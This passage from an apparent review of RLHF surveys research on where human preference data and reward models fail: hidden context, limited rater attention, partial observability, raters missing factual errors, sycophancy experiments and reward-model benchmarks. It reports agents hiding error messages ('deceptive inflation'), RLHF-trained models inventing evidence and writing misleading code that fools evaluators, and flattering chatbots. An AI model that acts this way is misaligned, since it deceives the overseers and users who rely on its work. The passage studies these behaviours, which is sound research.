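(The Borda count includes each answer's 50% tie with itself.) A is the best answer on average and wins both comparisons, but B gets the highest score because it beats C so heavily. If the pool contained only A and B, A would come first. So a good answer's score depends partly on which bad answers the developer sampled.

No algorithm can always tell from comparisons alone which answer is better on average. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, while answer B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. B is better on average. If B is worth 1 and −3 instead, A is better on average. Raters split 50–50 in both cases, so any method that uses only their choices must give the same ranking in both and get at least one wrong.

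The same loss of information can hide accuracy. Suppose the more polished of two answers gives the wrong tax deadline. One rater in ten is an expert who notices the error, and the other nine choose the polished answer, so the wrong answer wins 90% of comparisons. The experts' labels reflect their knowledge, but without a record of which raters were experts, the reward model cannot distinguish that knowledge from a minority's unusual taste.

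### Measuring the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a spread of scores for each answer. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that A beats B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread signals that the answer's value depends heavily on something the data leave out. For a whole dataset, they compute r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. They attribute the remainder to hidden context.

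The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Because the prompts revealed which criterion applied, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as a reward model. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and only 0.53 on the two combined. With the ten-score version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method therefore detected the mixture without information about which criterion applied to each pair, although no fixed value of r² marks a dataset as mixed.

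The spread also helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its spread reduced this to 20.3% for the mean-and-deviation version and 13.4% for the ten-score version. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.4% and 66.2%, respectively. The researchers tested the reward models only on choices between prepared answers and did not train a chatbot against them.

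The method misses blind spots that all raters share because it detects only qualities on which raters differ. If every rater misses the same error and prefers the same polished answer, their judgments agree, and the spread does not reveal the error.

A further limit is that comparisons cannot uniquely determine the means and deviations, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and deviations by the same positive number, leaves every choice probability unchanged. When raters compare only answers to the same prompt, the constant and the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt, which changes r².

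Fang and colleagues' remedy is to label each answer separately as above or below each of two quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the lower and a 50% chance of passing the higher. Its mean and standard deviation must then both be 1. The researchers took these labels from other reward models and AI judges, so a quality that the judges overlook stays hidden.

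Pairwise comparisons also don't show whether two answers please the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves this for normally distributed values and proposes asking raters to pick the best of three. Suppose answers A, B and C are equally good on average, so every pair splits 50–50. If each appeals to different raters, each wins about a third of three-way choices. If A and B appeal to exactly the same raters, C wins about half and A and B win about a quarter each.

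Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, raise a related objection to distributional preference learning, which is that a separate spread of reward values for each step of a task can't show whether the same group loses at every step or different groups lose at different steps. They instead learn a set of reward functions, meant to include one for each group. Their method repeatedly shuffles the recorded preferences, then goes through them in order and discards candidate reward functions that disagree with each one, so different shuffles favour different groups. They accept that the objection matters little for single chatbot answers, but it applies to longer tasks.

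### Close calls and hidden differences

Even raters with identical values can produce misleading data if they notice some differences more easily than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that A beats B as

d + m · (v(A) − v(B))

The value the rater would assign after careful study is v, m is how much of the difference in value affects her choice, and d is a default leaning, perhaps towards a familiar format. If d is zero, a difference in value of 0.2 with m = 1 and a difference of 4 with m = 0.05 both give log-odds of 0.2, or a 55% win rate. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A Bradley–Terry model gives both the same small gap in score.

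Extra labels are an expensive way to deal with low attention. Even if the developer knows m and there is no default leaning, they need at least 80 or so comparisons of the same pair to tell which answer is better in that 55% case with at most a 5% chance of error. Halving m roughly quadruples the minimum, and at m = 0 no number is enough. In practice the developer doesn't know m or d, and Xing proves that for any set of values and any set of win rates, some choice of defaults makes the two consistent.

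In one of Xing's examples, all raters value three answers, A, B and C, at 2, 1 and 0. The raters easily see the difference between B and C but not the other differences, so A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The fitted scores put B first, even though all raters value A most. The win rates are almost the same as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' table, where users wanted different things. From the comparisons alone, a developer can't tell whether raters disagreed or overlooked a difference.

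A developer can check whether any single score per answer fits the comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. In Xing's example they add up to 2.4, which predicts that A beats C 92% of the time, but A wins only 60% of the time. Xing looked for such mismatches in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. Mismatches accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). This is weak evidence for limited attention, because the excess is small and Xing notes that pooling different prompts and voters could also produce it.

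Win rates also don't measure how much a difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting a spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. If raters prefer the corrected answer 99% of the time in both cases, both corrections get the same reward gap of 4.6. Training often has to give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only which answer won can always find the model the developer would like best.

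One proposal is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. Five labellers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, which reportedly took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better one. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The comparison favours the model trained on amounts, but it suggests that the choices alone carried much less information about how strongly labellers preferred an answer. The labellers stated the amounts but did not pay them. A rater who misses a medical error would also offer nothing to have it corrected.

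### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues analyse a rater who has consistent values but incomplete information. An AI agent does something, s, and the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file. She forms a belief B(s | o), a probability for each thing that might have happened, and judges the observation by the expected value under that belief. Otherwise she follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard training ignores the belief and treats her choice as a judgment of s itself, so it learns how good s looks to her.

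In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package for graphics cards. It can also hide error messages. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, adding CUDA successfully is worth 11, a visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden failure −5. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure, so she values that log at −2. With a 50% chance that the CUDA installation works, the agent's options come out as follows:

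| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True expected value | Expected value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training favors the agent that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent increases the rater's overestimate of its work and scores better as a result. Hiding errors would stop improving the agent's score only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a short log conceals a failure.

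A rater who is too suspicious causes a different failure. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of working and the rater is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. The agent should stop, which is worth 1, but the rater values stopping at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 and the rater values it correctly, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an agent accepts a worse result so that the rater won't underrate it. In another of their examples, an agent prints a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that an installation worked.

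*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to go wrong in its model, provided each course of action always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the first must show at least one of them compared with the second. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

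### Correcting for what the rater believed

If a developer knew the rater's beliefs exactly, she could interpret each choice according to what the rater thought had happened. Lang and colleagues show that she could then infer the expected value of each observation from the choices, up to a constant. She could recover the true reward if no other reward function gave the same expected values for every observation.

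The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off, so the rater's choices determine only an average of the values of the two cases. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with errors switched off, and a correspondingly low value to success with errors visible, fits the choices just as well. The example with the long log passes even though the rater can't tell a silent success from no attempt, because rewards add up step by step and other logs that she reads correctly determine the value of making no attempt.

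Lang and colleagues ran four small tests with a simulated rater. Standard training chose the wrong behaviour in all four. Correcting for the rater's beliefs led to the right behaviour in three, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also proved that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered reward.

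Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose that a rater thinks in features, such as "correct" or "finished", because nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events in a computer. True value is a weighted sum of the features that are present, and the rater's judgement is a sum with the same weights over the features she believes are present. The ambiguity disappears if every real combination of features can be written as a weighted sum of combinations she believed in at some point.

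Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 2.0 and tidiness a weight of 0.2. She can't check facts, so she assumes that tidy answers are accurate and untidy ones are not. She then prefers tidy answers to untidy ones 90% of the time, whether or not they are accurate. Standard fitting gives tidiness a weight of 2.20 and accuracy a weight of zero, although she cares ten times as much about accuracy. A developer who knew about her assumption would learn only that the two weights add up to 2.20. If she also rated some answers in her own field, where she can judge accuracy regardless of tidiness, the developer could recover both weights.

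A developer rarely knows what raters assumed. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of the raters' beliefs is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model but have not tried it.

The training system itself may lack information, such as what a user intended. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a learner that must estimate the hidden situation with an imperfect model. More comparisons shrink one part of the paper's bound on the reward error, but not the part that comes from the imperfect model.

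### Assumptions that fail for real raters

Most of these results assume unlimited data, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually compare any two answers only once. One comparison is not enough to measure a pair's win rate, so the reward model has to estimate it from similar pairs. This brings back the problem of features that always occur together.

With real raters, problems that the theories treat separately occur together. Siththaranjan and colleagues study information that the training system lacks, and they allow raters to want different things and make random errors. Lang and colleagues study information that the rater lacks, but they model only one rater, whose values never change. They acknowledge that people don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula and expect real problems to be at least as bad as those in their model.

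Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitted scores rank answers correctly by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. That condition is unlikely to hold for qualities that are hard to check. Raters judge a three-line answer about a kettle much more reliably than a page of tax advice, so the noise differs from answer to answer.

A rater's beliefs about an agent can also become outdated. Lang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing its work. But training keeps changing the agent, so a rater who learned last month that its short logs can be trusted may be wrong about this month's version.

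Xing's model assumes that careful study would reveal an answer's value. This is plausible when the flaw is a wrong date. But if advice causes harm only six months later, a rater could study the answer carefully and still not foresee the harm. Only feedback collected after the harm appears could add that information to the data.

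## Experiments on raters: qualities that people overlook or undervalue

Researchers have measured how often raters miss errors such as a wrong tax deadline, and how much raters mark an answer down when they do notice one. These experiments usually compare raters' judgements with a more reliable measure, such as an expert's check or an answer key the raters can't see.

### Factual errors and confident wording

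Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked which faults lower an answer's overall rating. They collected 900 answers from four language models of the time and from human writers. The requests were to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each answer for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusing a reasonable request.

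The researchers kept the groups apart because looking for errors changes how people rate. When they also asked the error-checkers for overall scores, almost every type of error correlated more strongly with those scores than with the first group's scores.

They then fitted a regression that predicts the first group's scores from the second group's marks:

score ≈ w₀ − w₁e₁ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here eᵢ is 1 if the answer contains error i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the number of points the error takes off the score. Six of the ten error types lowered the score, refusal the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes the facts of the article.

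The four zero weights don't mean much, because the researchers used lasso regression, which penalizes every weight and so sets weakly supported ones to zero. With the penalty they chose and the standard form of the method, an error that occurs in 1% of answers gets no weight unless it lowers the score by about a full point. The four types, which included harmful content, were also the rarest. But the penalty can't explain the low weight on factual errors, because it shrinks the weights of rare errors most. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in about 6% of answers and refusals in only 2%, yet refusals got the largest weight.

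More likely, many raters didn't notice the factual errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers scored 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. They also worked fast, earning a median of more than £13 an hour at 30p for giving overall scores to a pair of answers and 60p for checking a pair for errors. That implies they typically spent less than a minute and a half on the scores and less than three minutes on the errors, although they were instructed to look facts up online when checking for errors.

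The regression can't confirm this because its weights, like the win rates in Xing's model, look the same whether raters overlook an error or don't mind it.

The researchers also planted mismatched answers, which came from the same model but responded to a different request, mainly to check that raters were paying attention. Raters passed this check, scoring the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the mismatched answers as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. An answer to the wrong question is no more likely to be false, and raters had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their marks for individual qualities. If so, asking raters whether an answer is accurate will partly measure how good they think it is overall.

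For a second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 new answers and used hidden instructions to vary the tone. In some, they told the model to sound uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and in others to sound authoritative. In further instructions, they asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 answers for each type of error. The table leaves out refusals.

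| Tone of the answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, although the researchers found them the least accurate. Crowdworkers marked over half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors they marked. Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), though good answers may come across as more assertive.

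Some of these figures are shaky. With 300 answers across five styles, each style had about 60, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only about seven errors versus fifteen. Cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is too large to be explained by small samples, but the "experts" had written the paper themselves and knew what they were testing.

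The models date from 2023, and the raters were members of the public with no special training. Presumably, specialists would catch more errors, and current models' errors would be harder to catch.

### Raters with money at stake

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave evaluators more time and a financial incentive to be right, and compared a model's output before and after reinforcement learning.

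In one task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 if they were correct and $1.50 if not. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people 15 minutes to read. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a problem, and could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers got the correct answers to the passage questions from readers who had no time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 tests per problem.

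The 35 people who evaluated passages were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 who evaluated programs were students with Python experience. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced each one.

For the passages, the researchers trained against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they used a rule that gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule roughly imitated how evaluators checked programs.

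| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

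Depending on the case, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's output. They tried at least as hard on that output. On passages, they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues read the outputs to see what training had changed. Both the trained and untrained models invented evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model backed one wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, and many passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the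 same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute that the original experiment shows ordinary training causing models to mislead. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model had received the passage, so neither could tell which answer was right. The policy had received only the first 480 or so tokens, which left out the information it needed in nearly 90% of cases. Its accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing.

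Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model and gave both the reward model and the policy the whole passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues told them that the omission was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long documents either.

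The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation. They found that the code for the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun that task. So the evidence that standard preference training makes a model more misleading is now weak for passages and uncertain for programs.

The critique doesn't apply to the evaluators' own mistakes. Even before any reinforcement learning, people who were paid to be right accepted over 40% of the wrong answers about passages and 30% of the wrong programs. The rerun also fits the earlier sections' account of blind spots, because accuracy improved when the reward could depend on it and stayed near chance when it couldn't. Wen and colleagues had similarly found that rewarding actual correctness made the model more accurate, and that its remaining errors then misled evaluators far less often.

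### Advice that feels good

Anyone with enough time and skill can find a wrong date or a bug in a program. Some advice contains no such error but leads the reader to do something harmful.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had blamed the poster in all four. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The agreeable chatbot endorsed people about as often as leading commercial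 systems do.

People who got the agreeable reply were less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the live chats, where the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. They were also more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

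Participants still rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher for quality. They also trusted the source more, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. Training on those ratings would reward the replies that had made an apology less likely. Ratings could capture the missing apology only if they were collected after the outcome was known, as with advice that does harm months later.

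Neither a warmer tone nor a label attributing the reply to a human significantly changed how agreeable replies affected people's judgements. Cheng and colleagues found that these replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect. The flattery is also easy to miss. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants often called the agreeable chatbots "objective" or "fair", and the more objective they thought the adviser was, the more its agreement affected them.

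It's less clear that becoming less willing to apologise was always bad. A crowd had judged the poster to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody knew who was at fault in the live chats. Cheng, Lee and colleagues say in their 2025 preprint that they chose ambiguous kinds of conflict on purpose, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone later made up.

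The experiments also had no neutral condition, so it is unclear whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval.

### Follow-up studies and criticisms

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The earlier study used different measures, but this result suggests that criticism accounted for part of the difference it found.

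Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People assigned to the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than people assigned to the neutral one did. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, but a rating at the end of a conversation can't capture this type of slow effect.

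Each of Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one kind of reply, whereas preference data come from comparing answers. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to preference training by having 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. In a separate experiment, people rated a sycophantic chatbot higher than a neutral one for emotional support but no higher for information. So people may well choose the flattering answer despite noticing that it isn't more informative.

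In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision about real money. Some of the 572 participants had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or nobody. They rated the AI's advice as much better than the human advice, by 0.89 standard deviations, and as more sycophantic. The AI affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

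Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, differences that could be due to chance. Maier and colleagues compared AI with people, not agreeable AI with critical AI, so the study doesn't replicate the work on conflicts. It could also have missed a modest effect. Still, ratings of advice rose by almost a full standard deviation without any detectable change in what people did.

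Critics of Cheng and colleagues have mostly criticized a different part of their paper, a survey of how often 11 AI models side with users. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases where the forum had found the poster at fault. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users tend to be argumentative, so almost any adviser would look sycophantic beside them. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to the journal *Science* in which the biologist Shaoshuai Meng points out that people flatter each other too.

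In their published reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human baseline is perfect but report similar results using crowdworkers' verdicts. The objection matters for claims that AI is more sycophantic than people, but less for the three experiments, which compared two kinds of reply. However, the imagined disputes in those experiments also relied on the forum's verdicts. Flattery can be a problem for a product however much people flatter each other. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

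### From the rater to the reward model

None of these studies shows whether a reward model learns to overlook or undervalue the same qualities as its raters. Hosking and colleagues draw conclusions only about the raters and note that a reward model could add its own biases.

A reward model can also learn to recognise qualities that most of its raters miss. If one rater in ten recognises the right tax deadline and the other nine choose at random, the right answer wins 55% of comparisons. A reward model that can recognise correct deadlines can learn this small advantage from enough data, and optimisation at β = 0.1 would turn it into odds of about 7 to 1. But if the other nine all prefer the wrong answer for its polish, the wrong answer wins. The result therefore depends on whether the raters' mistakes are random or systematic, and Hosking and colleagues' results on tone suggest that many are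 systematic.

It also depends on what the reward model can detect. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the two-test rule had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the verdicts and actual correctness (0.49). The rule therefore predicted the evaluators' verdicts, including their mistakes, better than actual correctness did. But the researchers had designed the rule to match those verdicts, and a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons may pick up something else.

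Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. The extra assertiveness could have come from the raters, the reward model, the optimisation or Llama's training text, so only tests of the reward model itself can isolate its effect.

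## Tests of trained reward models: which qualities the score responds to

A trained reward model can score any answer, so researchers can change one thing in an answer and see whether this affects the score. They can also inspect the model's intermediate calculations.

### What ranking accuracy can hide

The usual test is a benchmark of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair marked as better. A reward model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores that answer higher.

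A reward model's overall accuracy on a benchmark can hide a blind spot. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 30 of them the answers differ only in whether a fact is right. One reward model picks the better answer 90% of the time on every kind of pair. A second model is just as good on the other 970 pairs but doesn't respond to factual accuracy, so it gets about half of the 30 right by chance. Its overall accuracy is 88.8%. The margin of error on 1,000 pairs is about two points, so a developer could easily miss the difference. If the second model were right on 92% of the other 970 pairs, it would score 90.7% and rank above the first. In training, though, the blind spot matters on every prompt where the policy could get a fact wrong, which may be far more than 3% of prompts.

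*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a 2024 benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, includes a baseline that uses only response length. On hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, it matched human voters' preferences 59.8% of the time, more often than five of the trained reward models did. On questions with checkable answers, its accuracy was 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

### Benchmark scores and the results of training

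Frick and colleagues also tested whether benchmark results predict what a reward model does in training. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each picked preferred and rejected answers, and the researchers used each one's choices to train a separate version of Llama with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models.

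Ranking accuracy on human votes predicted the outcome of training better than the other measures tested. Accuracy on a reward model's weakest categories of prompt was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. The researchers suggest that training can exploit any weak area. But with only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. Four of the nine trained versions scored slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error.

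A larger study, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), found that the link between a reward model's benchmark score and later results depends on how developers use the reward model. The researchers used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from standard tests. The average quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. They then used 17 reward models in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. In PPO, the benchmark distinguished poor reward models from decent ones but little else, since reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the model being trained had different base models, even if the reward model was near the top of the benchmark.

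Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it keeps changing the answers that the reward model has to score. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same small model with each of two AI judges that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that how easily a reward model could be exploited mattered more than its benchmark score. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

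Part of the problem is that ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few help. Accuracy measures that weight mistakes by likely harm usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Testing one quality at a time

A developer who suspects a blind spot can test for it with pairs of responses that differ mainly in the suspected quality. *RewardBench 2* reports scores for six areas separately, which shows differences that an average would hide. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, averaged 76.5%, but it scored 96.4% on safety, 74.1% on factual accuracy and 41.9% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

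Testing whether a reward model favors correct answers requires deciding which answers are correct. For the factual questions, Malik and colleagues had language models insert subtle errors into some answers and two AI judges assess every answer. They kept an answer only if the judges agreed. The test therefore excluded answers whose errors only one judge caught, and it counted an answer as accurate if both judges missed its error.

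Even when a test measures a single quality, the average result can hide a problem. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (first titled *Misaligned by Reward*), Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and similar systems on social bias, safety and moral judgement. One test used pairs of continuations to a short text, one with a stereotype and the other with its opposite. The reward model Skywork-8B gave the opposite a higher score in 49% of 2,123 pairs, which looks neutral. But the figure was 36% for gender, 42% for professions, 57% for race and 60% for religion. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse. Models with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes.

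Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. The reward model ArmoRM was almost perfectly neutral when only the pronoun in a sentence changed, yet it scored the gender stereotype higher in about two-thirds of the stereotype pairs. Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to take a group's perspective doesn't fully solve the problem.

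Some apparent blind spots come from the test. On pairs about everyday morality, INF-ORM gave the acceptable action the higher score only 39% of the time. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to the prompt, the figure rose to 99.6%. They now attribute the poor results to the test's format. A developer who saw only the first figure might pay for new training data on a quality that the model could already score correctly.

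*One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, directly tested five strong reward models for spurious features. The models still gave higher scores to longer, sycophantic and overconfident answers, despite earlier work on all three biases. The tests also found biases towards the style of particular language models and biases related to the order of answers. A later section describes a similar direct test on answers that disempower users.

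### Reading qualities from the internal state

A reward model might ignore correctness because it never represents it, or it might represent correctness and give it no weight. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, looked for qualities inside the model. A typical reward model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum:

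r = h · w

The researchers froze the model and trained a new layer, called a probe, to predict a label such as "correct" or "incorrect" from h. If the probe predicts the label accurately for new answers, h contains information about that quality.

They trained probes for six qualities, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers for each and testing on about 1,000 more. The easy version of the test had two labels per quality and the hard version had three, such as "incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct". The main results cover 16 models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, five of them baselines. On the hard version, the probes' accuracy was as follows:

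| Quality | Median of the 16 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 73% | 87% |
| Helpfulness | 68% | 73% |
| Coherence | 68% | 73% |
| Verbosity | 62% | 67% |
| Complexity | 57% | 61% |
| Correctness | 44% | 52% |

Correctness was the weakest quality for 12 of the models, and coherence was the weakest for the other four. Guessing among three equally common labels would score 33%. The labels may partly explain the low score for correctness, since no probe could predict the ratings well if the raters missed errors.

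The results on the easy version need some caution because five of the 16 models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. Huo and colleagues say they balanced the labels, but identical scores from such different models suggest that the probes were giving the more common label every time.

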